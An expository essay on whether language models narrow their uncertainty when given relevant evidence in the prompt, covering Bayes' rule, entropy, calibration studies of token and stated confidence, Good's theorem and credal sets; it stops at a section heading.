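# Whether AI systems narrow their uncertainty when given relevant evidence in context

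## The question and the two ways to read a model's uncertainty

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns probabilities to what might come next. People who ask these models questions often supply material that bears on the answer, such as a report or a table of measurements. *In-context evidence* is information in the model's prompt (the text the model receives) that the model can use without any change to its weights, the numbers set by training. Good evidence usually makes a person less unsure. Whether it does the same for language models is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because a model has more than one kind of uncertainty and each can be measured in several ways.

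Suppose we ask a model whether Anna Reuter, an invented composer, grew up in Graz, Linz, Salzburg or Villach. With nothing else in the prompt, the model gives each town a probability of 25%. We then ask again, this time placing above the question a letter in which Reuter's father complains about the rent on the family's flat in Linz. If the model moves to 85% on Linz and 5% on each of the other towns, its uncertainty has narrowed. If it stays at 25% each, it hasn't used the letter. If it moves to 85% on Linz after a letter about the weather, its uncertainty has also narrowed, but for no good reason. We therefore need to know both how far the model's uncertainty fell and how far it should have fallen.

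### How text in the prompt reaches the answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens produced so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of these steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A decoding procedure then turns the probabilities into text. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual options. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws tokens at random, so one prompt can yield different answers on different runs. The letter from Linz can change the answer only as part of the prompt, which sits to the right of the bar in the formula.

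Solved examples work the same way. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) describes a prompt that pairs a question about Madrid with the answer "Spain" and then asks about Paris. The example shows the model what sort of reply to give without any training, which is called in-context learning or few-shot prompting. Examples can also provide data. A list of ten past coin tosses, for instance, shows the model a format and gives it information about the coin.

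### Bayes' rule, relevance and entropy

The standard account of how evidence should change a belief is Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Here $P(H)$ is the prior, the probability before the evidence, and $P(H \mid E)$ is the posterior, the probability after it. Evidence is relevant when it is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose the father's letter is 17 times as probable if Reuter grew up in Linz as if she grew up in any of the other towns. The four towns were equally probable before the letter, so the odds are now 17 to 1 to 1 to 1, and the probability of Linz is 17/20, or 85%. The ratio of 17 is a Bayes factor. Its logarithm, the *log Bayes factor*, can be added across pieces of evidence that are independent given the hypothesis. A letter about the weather is equally probable whichever town she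 grew up in, so its Bayes factor is 1, its log Bayes factor is 0, and the posterior equals the prior.

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Four towns at 25% each give an entropy of 2 bits, the same as two tosses of a fair coin. After the letter, Linz contributes about 0.20 bits and each of the other towns about 0.22, for a total of roughly 0.85, so the letter has removed a little over one bit. If the model had started out nearly sure of Salzburg, the same letter could have correctly raised the entropy, because Bayes' rule guarantees a fall only on average over the evidence that might have turned up.

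### The next outcome and the rate behind it

The next toss of a fair coin has one bit of entropy, however many past tosses the prompt lists. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, the uncertainty that remains even when the source is fully known.

If a coin's bias is unknown and every rate of heads between 0 and 1 is equally credible, the next toss again has one bit of entropy. If the prompt then lists 100 tosses, 50 of them heads, the correct probability of heads on the next toss is still 0.5, so its entropy is still one bit. But the tosses narrow the central 95% range for the rate of heads from 0.025–0.975 to about 0.40–0.60. An experimenter who measured only the entropy of the next toss would conclude that the model had learned nothing from the 100 tosses.

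A standard identity separates the two parts. Writing $\theta$ for the rate and $y$ for the next toss,

$$H[y] = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[y \mid \theta]\big] + I[y;\theta]$$

The expectation is the aleatoric part, the entropy that would remain on average if we knew the rate. The mutual information $I[y;\theta]$ is *epistemic uncertainty*, the part that more data about the source could remove. For the coin, the one bit is 0.72 aleatoric and 0.28 epistemic before the tosses, and 0.993 aleatoric and 0.007 epistemic after them.

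Liang and colleagues use $\theta$ in this identity for the network's weights, so "epistemic" uncertainty is what more training data could remove. This differs from uncertainty about a coin described in the prompt. They also repeat a warning from earlier work that the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on what counts as an input, because two classes that overlap on one feature may separate once a second is added.

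### Reading uncertainty from the output probabilities

A *readout* is the procedure a researcher uses to get a belief or an uncertainty from a model. *Implicit uncertainty* comes from the token probabilities or from the spread of sampled answers. *Stated uncertainty* is what the model reports, in words, percentages or intervals, when asked. Steyvers and Peters (2025) make the same distinction in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, where they call the two implicit and explicit confidence.

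Multiple-choice questions give the simplest implicit readout, since the probabilities on the letters A to D form a distribution. Open answers are harder because the same answer can be written in different ways. "10 cents" and "$0.10" mean the same thing, but a token-level measure counts the split between them as uncertainty. Semantic entropy deals with this by sampling several answers, grouping those that share a meaning, and computing entropy over the groups. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) uses a common grouping test, which puts two answers together if a separate language model judges that each entails the other. If five samples split into groups of three, one and one, the entropy is 1.37 bits. With five samples the measure runs from 0 to 2.32 bits, as *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) notes, so it is coarse unless one samples a lot. Researchers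 weight each group either by the probability of its members or by how often they turn up, and *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) compares the two methods.

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested the measure on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, and found a mean of 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, too small a gap to tell them apart reliably. For the study of in-context evidence, this is less a defect than a consequence of what entropy measures, which is how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. A misleading document that leads the model to the same false answer in every sample will reduce entropy to zero.

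Wagner and Abend raise a deeper objection, which is that token probabilities are probabilities of words and match the probabilities of events only under special conditions. When asked to predict the next toss of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a model that imitates text will give "heads" a probability equal to that word's share in the writing it learned from. A model trained to give the best answer should put all its probability on "heads", since that guess is right most often. Neither model has made a mistake, even though neither gives "heads" a probability of 70%.

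Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, measured how wide this gap can be. Dixon built simulated cases with an exactly known posterior over three states, gave the evidence to two small OpenAI models, and recorded the probabilities of the permitted replies. The entropy of those raw probabilities had essentially no correlation with the entropy of the true posterior ($r \approx -0.001$). After Dixon fitted a correction on separate cases, the correlation rose to 0.742, so the probabilities did contain information about the true uncertainty that their raw entropy failed to show. This is one experiment with tightly constrained replies, but it is a reason for caution about treating a fall in raw token entropy as a fall in uncertainty about the world.

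Written reasoning also makes a model's uncertainty harder to interpret. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) separates uncertainty about an answer before any reasoning from uncertainty given one particular chain of reasoning. In models that take images as well as text, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning usually improved accuracy but tended to make token-based scores worse at ranking answers, because the reasoning already implies an answer and probability concentrates on that answer. If a model reads a document, writes out its reasoning and then answers with near certainty, some of that certainty may come from the reasoning rather than the document.

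### Asking the model for a percentage or an interval

Wagner and Abend's remedy is to have the model state probabilities directly. These can refer to the event itself or to its underlying rate, and getting them doesn't require token probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models. The stated probabilities are poor in practice, though the approach seems right in principle.

The confidence levels a model states for mutually exclusive answers should total 100%, but often don't. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) collected stated confidence in each of four such options. The average totals ranged from roughly 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answer, and from 198% to 315% when the prompt presented it as the model's own. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy,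 and 25 to 60 points above token confidence on the same questions.

Intervals do no better. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked for ranges around order-of-magnitude estimates, such as the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania. For GPT-4o-mini they compared the stated ranges with ranges built from the model's own token probabilities:

| Requested coverage | Stated interval contains the truth | Token-probability interval contains the truth |
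|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The stated intervals hardly respond to the level requested. More capable models have the same trouble. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, put 400 questions about population statistics to eleven models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Raising the models' reasoning effort widened the intervals on average without improving that rate, so the width of a stated interval can change for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence. (These are ranges for a quantity. A lower and an upper probability for a single event are another matter.)

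Stated confidence and token probability carry partly different information, so they can diverge when evidence arrives. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) intervened on the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They located a confidence signal that forms just after the answer, before the model has to report a number. This signal explained a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities left unexplained.

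### The comparison depends on the protocol

Published comparisons disagree about which readout to trust. On 200 records of market commentary, Dixon found that choosing the state from phrase probabilities was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for printed percentages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence was worse calibrated than token probability on exam questions in African languages, but about as well calibrated in English.

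Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, showed that the measurement procedure can determine which of the two readings performs better. They had five open models answer questions from four datasets, for 20 settings in total. The prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then held fixed the answer, the stated probability and whether the answer was judged correct. They varied only the text that preceded the answer when they computed its token score, the geometric mean of its token probabilities. One version had only the question and the cue "Answer:". Another moved that cue into the model's own reply. A third used the full original prompt, including its request for a probability.

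They evaluated the scores with two metrics. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one, and random scores would give 0.5.

| Score for the same answers | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
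| Stated probability | .433 | .702 |
| Token score, bare question | .309 | .568 |
| Token score, cue moved to the reply | .297 | .549 |
| Token score, original prompt | .308 | .757 |

Stated confidence has a higher AUROC than token confidence after the bare question, but a lower one after the original prompt. Average ECE changes little between the two only because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. In a typical setting, switching between the bare question and the original prompt moved the ECE gap between stated and token confidence by .287, compared with an average gap of .304. For AUROC, the gap moved by .189 and averaged .145. On each metric, the better-performing confidence measure changed in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only changes supported by the statistical intervals.

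Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. When Kim and Kang started from a prompt that asked only for a short guess, the shifts shrank to .113 and .050, and no supported flips remained. With multiple-choice answers, the AUROC verdict never flipped. The main tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and short English answers without reasoning, though the shift also appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters.

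The average token score rose from .149 after the bare question to .732 after the original prompt, even though the answers were identical and no evidence was added. Adding a document also changes the text before the answer, so an experiment that compares a prompt with a document to a bare question mixes the effect of the evidence with the effect of a different prompt. Such an experiment needs a control in which the added text is irrelevant. Dixon ran a small experiment with such a control, using twelve cases for each model. An irrelevant administrative sentence changed the reply probabilities by .047 and .072 in the two models (in total variation, the largest change in the probability of any set of replies), while contradictory evidence changed them by .174 and .258.

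### Calibration and sensitivity to evidence

Most of the work above grades confidence by calibration, meaning that about 75% of the answers a model gives with 75% confidence should be right. Calibration is a property of averages, so a model can be calibrated even if its confidence doesn't depend on the evidence at all. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. For 50 of them, the prompt contains a document that settles the answer, and the model gets all 50 right. It guesses on the other 50 and gets 25 right. If it reports 75% confidence every time, its calibration error is zero, but it has no *sensitivity to evidence*, by which I mean only a change in reported confidence when the evidence changes.

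Steyvers and Peters use "sensitivity" for something else, namely how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is what AUROC measures.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found a related failure in real confidence methods. In an initial simulation, a scorer that always gave 0.5 had a calibration error of zero when half the answers were right, even though its score never changed. A scorer based only on question difficulty, regardless of the answer, reached an AUROC of .83. The researchers then tested five confidence methods on nine models and four question sets, and measured how much further apart the scores were for answers that differed in meaning than for answers that agreed. The best-calibrated method, a separately trained classifier, scored .072 on this measure, below the .091 for random numbers. Stated confidence scored .065 and raw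 token probability scored .194.

Part of that shortfall comes from how the measure is calculated. It uses raw differences in confidence, so a method whose scores fall in a narrow range will do badly on it. Platt scaling, which only rescales the token score with two fitted numbers, lowers the result from .194 to .045. But this doesn't explain the whole shortfall. When asked about the genre of the sitcom *Amen*, one large Mistral model kept its stated confidence between .85 and .95 for several incompatible genres.

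Xia and colleagues changed the answers but not the evidence. Their result means that a good calibration score cannot rule out that a method ignores evidence, but it does not establish that calibrated methods do so. The direct test is to hold the question fixed and change the evidence, as Dixon did with the corrected phrase probabilities. Removing evidence increased the error against the true posterior in both models, and contradictory evidence moved the estimate in the right direction in 95.8% and 100% of repeats. But placing the same evidence before the state definitions, which adds no information, pushed the estimate outside the agreed margin in 29% and 19% of cases.

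## When Bayes' rule requires uncertainty to shrink

Experimenters who change the evidence in a prompt can use Bayes' rule as a standard for how the model's uncertainty should respond. The rule guarantees only that uncertainty falls on average, so a particular piece of evidence can leave a perfectly rational reader less sure than before.

### The average over what might have turned up

Let $X$ be the unknown, such as the town where Anna Reuter grew up, and let $Y$ be an observation we haven't made yet, such as the contents of an unopened letter. Each possible content $y$ would leave us with some entropy $H(X \mid Y=y)$. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ averages these, giving each content a weight equal to its probability:

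$$H(X \mid Y) = \sum_y p(y)\,H(X \mid Y=y) = H(X) - I(X;Y)$$

Here $I(X;Y)$ is the mutual information between the unknown and the observation. The proof that it is never negative takes one step. The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of several logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Therefore

$$-I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x)\,p(y)}{p(x,y)} \;\le\; \log_2 \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y) \;\le\; \log_2 1 = 0$$

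Conditional entropy thus cannot exceed the original entropy, and the two are equal only when $X$ and $Y$ are independent. In the standard textbook, *Elements of Information Theory*, Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas warn that this is true "only on the average". A specific piece of new evidence in a court case might increase uncertainty about the verdict, even though evidence reduces it on average.

Part of the confusion comes from two meanings of "information gain". *A Note About Negative Information* (Gureckis, 2021) explains that information theorists use the term for the average reduction in uncertainty, $I(X;Y)$, while cognitive scientists often use it for the reduction after one particular outcome, $H(X) - H(X \mid Y=y)$. Only the second can be negative.

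Variance behaves in the same way. For an unknown quantity $\theta$, such as a coin's rate of heads,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid Y)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid Y]\big)$$

The last term measures how much our estimate would vary across possible observations. It can't be negative, so the average variance after the observation can't exceed the variance before it.

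Both results rest on the fact that the possible posteriors average out to the prior. Before opening the letter, we can expect it to change the probability of Linz, but we can't expect it to raise that probability on average, because then we should raise it now. Entropy and variance are both concave functions of a belief, so each is at least as high for the prior as it is, on average, for the posteriors. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, argues that any acceptable measure of an experiment's information measures how much the experiment's likelihood ratios vary.

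Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, apply the entropy formula to text in a prompt. They take the entropy of the model's distribution over answers without added context and subtract the average entropy across the contexts that might have been added. For a Bayesian reader the difference can't be negative, because the distribution without context is the average of the distributions with each possible context. A language model might not meet this condition, because it computes its answer to the bare question from a different prompt, and Kim and Kang's experiments showed how much a change of prompt can move token scores when the evidence stays the same. The model's entropy could therefore rise on average when context is added, which would be a sign of incoherence.

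### A surprising result

Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.9. A test gives the expected result with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. The expected result then has probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, and the surprising one has probability 0.18.

| | Chance of this result | Probability of the hypothesis | Entropy (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
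| Before the test | | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.090 |
| After the expected result | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| After the surprising result | 0.18 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| Average after the test | | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.055 |

The surprising result rightly more than doubles the entropy, because the evidence against the hypothesis is exactly as strong as the earlier reasons for it, which leaves no grounds to favour either side. The statistician Dennis Lindley wrote in a 1956 paper, which Gureckis quotes, that a surprising value can leave us less sure of a quantity than we were before the experiment.

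If independent repeats of the test keep giving the surprising result, the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.1 and then 0.01, while entropy goes from 0.47 bits to 1, 0.47 and then 0.10. A reader who starts confidently wrong has to pass through high uncertainty to become confidently right. After two surprising results, the entropy is back where it started even though the belief has reversed, so an experimenter who recorded only entropy would see no change.

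*George and the NIE* (2007), a satirical blog post, illustrates the mistake of assuming that evidence always reduces uncertainty. Its character George thinks Iran probably has an active nuclear weapons programme, then receives a new intelligence report. He reasons that conditioning reduces entropy and that a lower probability would mean higher entropy, so the report must have raised the probability of a programme, whatever its contents. But conditioning reduces entropy on average over possible reports, so it need not do so for the one he received. George is also wrong that a lower probability must mean higher entropy, since a fall from 0.9 to 0.05 would lower it.

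Even the average depends on whose probabilities we use to compute it. The table's average of 0.26 bits uses the reader's own estimate that the surprising result turns up 18% of the time. If an experimenter collects only cases in which the hypothesis is false, the surprising result turns up 90% of the time, and the average entropy after the test is 0.91 bits, nearly double the starting value. Gureckis describes simulations by Fred Callaway in which a badly wrong prior made the average information gain negative. Similarly, if researchers choose questions that a language model gets confidently wrong and add correct documents to the prompt, the model may become less certain on most of them even if it updates perfectly.

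### Two tosses and forty

As in the earlier example of a coin with 100 listed tosses, uncertainty about the coin's rate of heads can fall while entropy about the next toss stays at 1 bit. If every rate is again equally credible at first, the probability of heads after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. This is 0.5 both for one head in two tosses and for twenty in forty, so the entropy is the same, but the standard deviation for the rate is 0.22 after two tosses and 0.08 after forty.

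The difference appears when the coin is tossed again. One more head after two tosses raises the prediction to 0.60, but one more after forty raises it only to 0.51. Researchers can use this to measure the weight of a model's belief, which is the number of new observations that would count as much as its current prediction.

Uncertainty about the rate doesn't have to fall with every toss either. After ten heads in ten tosses, the rate's standard deviation is 0.077. If the eleventh toss is a tail, it rises to 0.096, and entropy about the next toss rises from 0.41 bits to 0.62. The ten heads suggested that the coin almost always lands heads, and the tail makes a wider range of rates credible again.

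### Good's theorem

Evidence can be worth collecting even if it leaves us less sure. In a 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good proved that making a free observation before choosing how to act never lowers a person's expected utility, where utility is a numerical measure of how good an outcome is for that person. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

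Write $u(a,h)$ for the utility of act $a$ if hypothesis $h$ is true, and $e_k$ for the possible results of the observation. Someone who chooses now takes the single act with the highest expected utility:

$$\max_a \sum_k \sum_h P(h)\,P(e_k \mid h)\,u(a,h)$$

Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result:

$$\sum_k \max_a \sum_h P(h)\,P(e_k \mid h)\,u(a,h)$$

The second quantity is at least as large as the first, because someone who chooses an act separately for each result can still choose the same act every time. The two are equal if one act is best whatever the result.

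Suppose we can bet on the hypothesis from the table, winning \$1 if it is true and losing \$4 if it is false. Betting without running the test earns $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.50$ dollars on average. If we run the test first and bet only after the expected result, we earn 0.77 dollars on average. The whole gain of 27 cents comes from the surprising result, which leaves us less certain but lets us avoid a bet that would lose money on average.

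The proof is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. One premise is that gathering evidence costs nothing and doesn't change the options. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates a violation with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography who could first find out who the villain is, which would spoil the novel. Wheeler gives the usual reply that such cases are not exceptions, because they involve a hidden cost of learning.

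That reply works for the match and the novel, but less well for another of Schwarz's cases. A reliable predictor has put \$1 in a black box if she foresaw that you would look out of the window, and \$2 in a white box if she foresaw that you wouldn't. You think both forecasts equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box, worth \$1 on average. If you do look, looking convinces you that the money is in the black box, so you take that one, which by your present estimate is worth only 50 cents on average. The change of belief itself causes the harm, at least for someone who values acts by what they cause. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes a related failure in games, where a player's own acts can alter the probabilities of the relevant states. It also lists a technical condition: the prior must be a proper probability distribution that adds up in the ordinary way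 even over infinitely many possibilities.

Good also assumes that people know they will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a brain parasite to make them update on the opposite of whatever they observe, and so has good reason not to look. Of Good's assumptions, this is the most doubtful for language models. If a model treats irrelevant documents as informative, its users may do better to leave them out.

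Another premise is that the possible observations exclude one another, so that we learn exactly which of them occurred. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, question this with an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions. At a glance you can place the hand only to within one position. If it points at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you now give "even" a probability of 2/3, although the hand is at an odd position. The same kind of error happens at every position. Someone who can buy a bet on odd or on even, each costing 60 cents and paying \$1 if it wins, should therefore not look, because looking always leads them to buy the losing bet. Each look reduces the entropy about odd or even from 1 bit to 0.92 but makes the wrong answer more probable.

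One objection is that a glance would favour the middle position, and the problem does disappear if the true position gets 80% probability. Ahmed and Salow reply that, with suitable prices, the problem returns whenever each neighbouring position gets more than 25%, and that such eyesight is possible.

The last premise is expected utility, which the Allais paradox puts in doubt. Many people prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. But they also prefer a certain \$1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of \$5 million, an 89% chance of \$1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If they learn before choosing that the draw falls outside the 89% of cases where their choice makes no difference, both problems reduce to the same choice between \$1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of \$5 million. In at least one of the problems, learning this would leave them willing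 to take the option they had rejected, so they have a reason to refuse the information. Defenders of expected utility answer that such people would pay a bookmaker to withhold information, and that this counts against their preferences. Ahmed and Salow think neither side has settled the matter.

The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act partly for what it indicates about facts the act can't change. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that it can fail for people who represent their uncertainty about a claim with a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

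Not all of these objections apply to the entropy result, which assumes nothing about utility but does require Bayesian updating and mutually exclusive observations.

Good also considered evidence that a person already has. He treated it as a record, so consulting it counts as one more free observation. The same reasoning applies to a document already in a model's prompt.

### Wrong likelihoods, repeated evidence and doubtful sources

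Every calculation so far has used the reader's own likelihoods, the probabilities the reader assigns to the evidence under each hypothesis. If these are wrong, uncertainty can shrink when it should not. Suppose a reader gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and believes that a test is right 90% of the time, when in fact its results are random. The result moves the reader's probability to 0.9 or 0.1. Either way, entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.47, and the reader is 90% confident in a conclusion that is right only half the time.

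Counting evidence twice has a similar effect. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, write the standard formula for successive pieces of evidence:

$$P(h \mid y_1,\dots,y_k) \propto P(h)\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(y_i \mid h)$$

Multiplying the likelihoods in this way is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. The letter from Reuter's father, with its Bayes factor of 17, raised the probability of Linz from 25% to 85%. Suppose the prompt also contains a newspaper article that only repeats the letter. A reader who multiplies by 17 again gets odds of 289 to 1 for Linz over each of the other towns, which means a probability of 99% and an entropy of 0.10 bits instead of the correct 0.85 bits.

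The general result is the data processing inequality. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, and someone who already has $Y$ learns nothing more about $X$ from $Z$. Copies, translations and summaries of a document therefore give no further evidence to someone who has the original, unless their writers added something they knew from elsewhere. A journalist who checked the letter against the town's records would have added evidence.

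Dependence can also make two documents more informative together than separately. One letter might mention only that the Reuters live in the same town as the Hubers, and another only that the Hubers live in Linz. Neither letter alone need make any town more likely for the Reuters, but together they show that the Reuters live in Linz. An experimenter therefore has to consider what else is in the prompt before using a document as an irrelevant control.

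Evidence from an unreliable source is weaker but not worthless. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the father's letter is a forgery whose author chose one of the four towns at random. A genuine letter would name the right town with probability 0.85 and each wrong one with probability 0.05. A letter naming Linz then raises the probability of Linz to 55%, and entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.71. If the source always named a wrong town, the letter would rule out Linz and leave three equally likely towns, or 1.58 bits. Ahmed and Salow make the same point about a racing tipster. However unreliable the bettor thinks the tipster is, a free tip never lowers the bettor's expected winnings, calculated from the bettor's own probabilities before hearing it. They add that the tip may still mislead the bettor on the day.

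A surprising report should also change how much we trust its source. Suppose a document contradicts the earlier hypothesis, which had a probability of 0.9. The document is equally likely to come from a source that is right 90% of the time or from one that guesses at random. The probability of the hypothesis should fall only to 0.79, and the probability that the source is the reliable one should fall from 0.5 to 0.26. An experimenter who assumed the source was reliable would expect the hypothesis to fall to 0.5, and would wrongly conclude that a model answering 0.79 had ignored the evidence. The experiment has a single correct answer only if the prompt makes clear how reliable the source is.

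### Judging a single prompt

A rise in uncertainty after one prompt therefore does not prove that a model made an error. If 100 prompts are built from the test in the table, with each result appearing at its expected frequency, a perfect reasoner's entropy falls on 82 of them and rises on 18. A researcher who counted every rise as an error would report an 18% error rate for this reasoner, even though it made no errors, and a 0% error rate for a model whose uncertainty fell every time.

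To judge a model's response to a single prompt, a researcher needs to know the correct posterior. Filbry and colleagues fix the prior, calculate the exact posterior after each result, and measure how far the model's probabilities are from it. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions match, in the version that heavily penalises a model for ruling out a hypothesis that the evidence still allows. After the surprising result in the table, a model that moves to 0.5 scores zero, even though its entropy has more than doubled. A model that stays at 0.9 keeps its low entropy but scores 0.74 bits.

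## Sets of probabilities: when they narrow and when they do not move

Every posterior in the last section came from a single prior that someone had to choose. For a coin of unknown bias, we treated every rate of heads as equally credible, which gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. A coin known to be fair also gets 0.5. Some philosophers and statisticians, among them Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce, think the same number should not represent both cases. They represent belief by a set of probability distributions, called a *credal set*. Evidence then reduces uncertainty when it brings the members of the set closer together, which depends heavily on which distributions the set contained at the start.

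### One number for ignorance and for balance

Two possibilities can be evenly balanced because plenty of evidence points equally both ways or because there is no evidence at all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains in its account of Joyce's argument. If a hundred coin tosses split evenly, we have evidence for a probability of 0.5. If the coin has never been tossed, our only reason for choosing 0.5 is that nothing favours either side. Joyce would represent belief about a coin known to be fair by the single value 0.5, and belief about the untested coin by every value from 0 to 1.

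Symmetry doesn't always determine a single probability. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, discusses an urn that contains a hundred marbles of unknown colours. The probability that a marble drawn at random is black is 1/2 if we treat "black" and "not black" as equally likely, but 1/11 if we treat the eleven basic colours named in English as equally likely.

Describing people's choices also seems to require more than a single probability for each event. In Daniel Ellsberg's problem, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse, so no single distribution fits both. A credal set can give red exactly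 1/3 and blue anything from 0 to 2/3, and someone who avoids bets with unknown odds will then have both preferences.

As we saw with two tosses and forty, a single distribution over a coin's rate of heads does record how much evidence supports a prediction, because a new toss changes a well-supported prediction less. But it still assigns the same value to a bet on the next toss of either coin, so it can't justify a preference for betting on the fair one. Defenders of single distributions can reply that it may not need to. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein trace Ellsberg's pattern to the rule of thumb, sensible in daily life, that whoever offers a bet may have rigged it.

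Adam Elga has raised a more direct objection. Suppose someone offers us two bets in turn on a coin of unknown bias. One loses \$10 on heads and wins \$15 on tails, and the other does the opposite. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain \$5. But if our credal set for heads runs from 0 to 1, the expected value of each bet ranges from −\$10 to \$15, so refusing both seems permissible. Elga concluded that rational belief must be precise. Critics found decision rules for credal sets that do forbid refusing both, and Elga has accepted the correction. Others deny that refusing both is irrational. I find the objection more troubling for theories of choice than for credal sets as a record of what the evidence supports, which is the role that matters here.

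### Lower and upper probability

For a credal set $\mathcal{P}$ and an event $A$, the lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest values that the members give to $A$:

$$\underline{P}(A)=\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}P(A),\qquad \overline{P}(A)=\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}P(A)$$

The *credal width* is the upper probability minus the lower. The upper probability of $A$ is always 1 minus the lower probability of "not $A$". The bounds only summarize the set. In Ellsberg's urn, the probabilities of blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but the two intervals don't show that these probabilities total exactly 2/3 in every member of the set.

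Levi distinguished an imprecise belief, represented by a set of probabilities (a credal set), from a precise belief that its holder can report only roughly. *Vague Credence* (Lyon 2015) compares the imprecise belief to a cloud with no exact edge and the precise one to a marble weighed on a poor scale. The difference matters for language models because a model's stated probability may vary with the wording of the question. That spread could come only from how the model reports its belief, in which case it isn't a credal set.

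The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately and collect the results. Walley named this the generalised Bayes rule. The new bounds are

$$\underline{P}(A\mid E)=\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\frac{P(A\cap E)}{P(E)},\qquad \overline{P}(A\mid E)=\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\frac{P(A\cap E)}{P(E)}$$

provided that every member gives $E$ a probability above zero. Take the letter that was 17 times as probable if Anna Reuter grew up in Linz as if she grew up in any other town. A member that starts with probability $p$ for Linz moves to $17p/(1+16p)$. If the members start between 0.10 and 0.40, they end between 0.65 and 0.92, and the width falls slightly, from 0.30 to 0.27. If they start between 0.01 and 0.10, they end between 0.15 and 0.65, and the width rises from 0.09 to 0.51. The members agreed that Linz was unlikely, but they disagreed by a factor of ten about how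 unlikely, and the letter made that disagreement visible. So a single piece of good evidence can widen a credal set, just as it can raise the entropy of a single distribution.

### Walley's model for two outcomes

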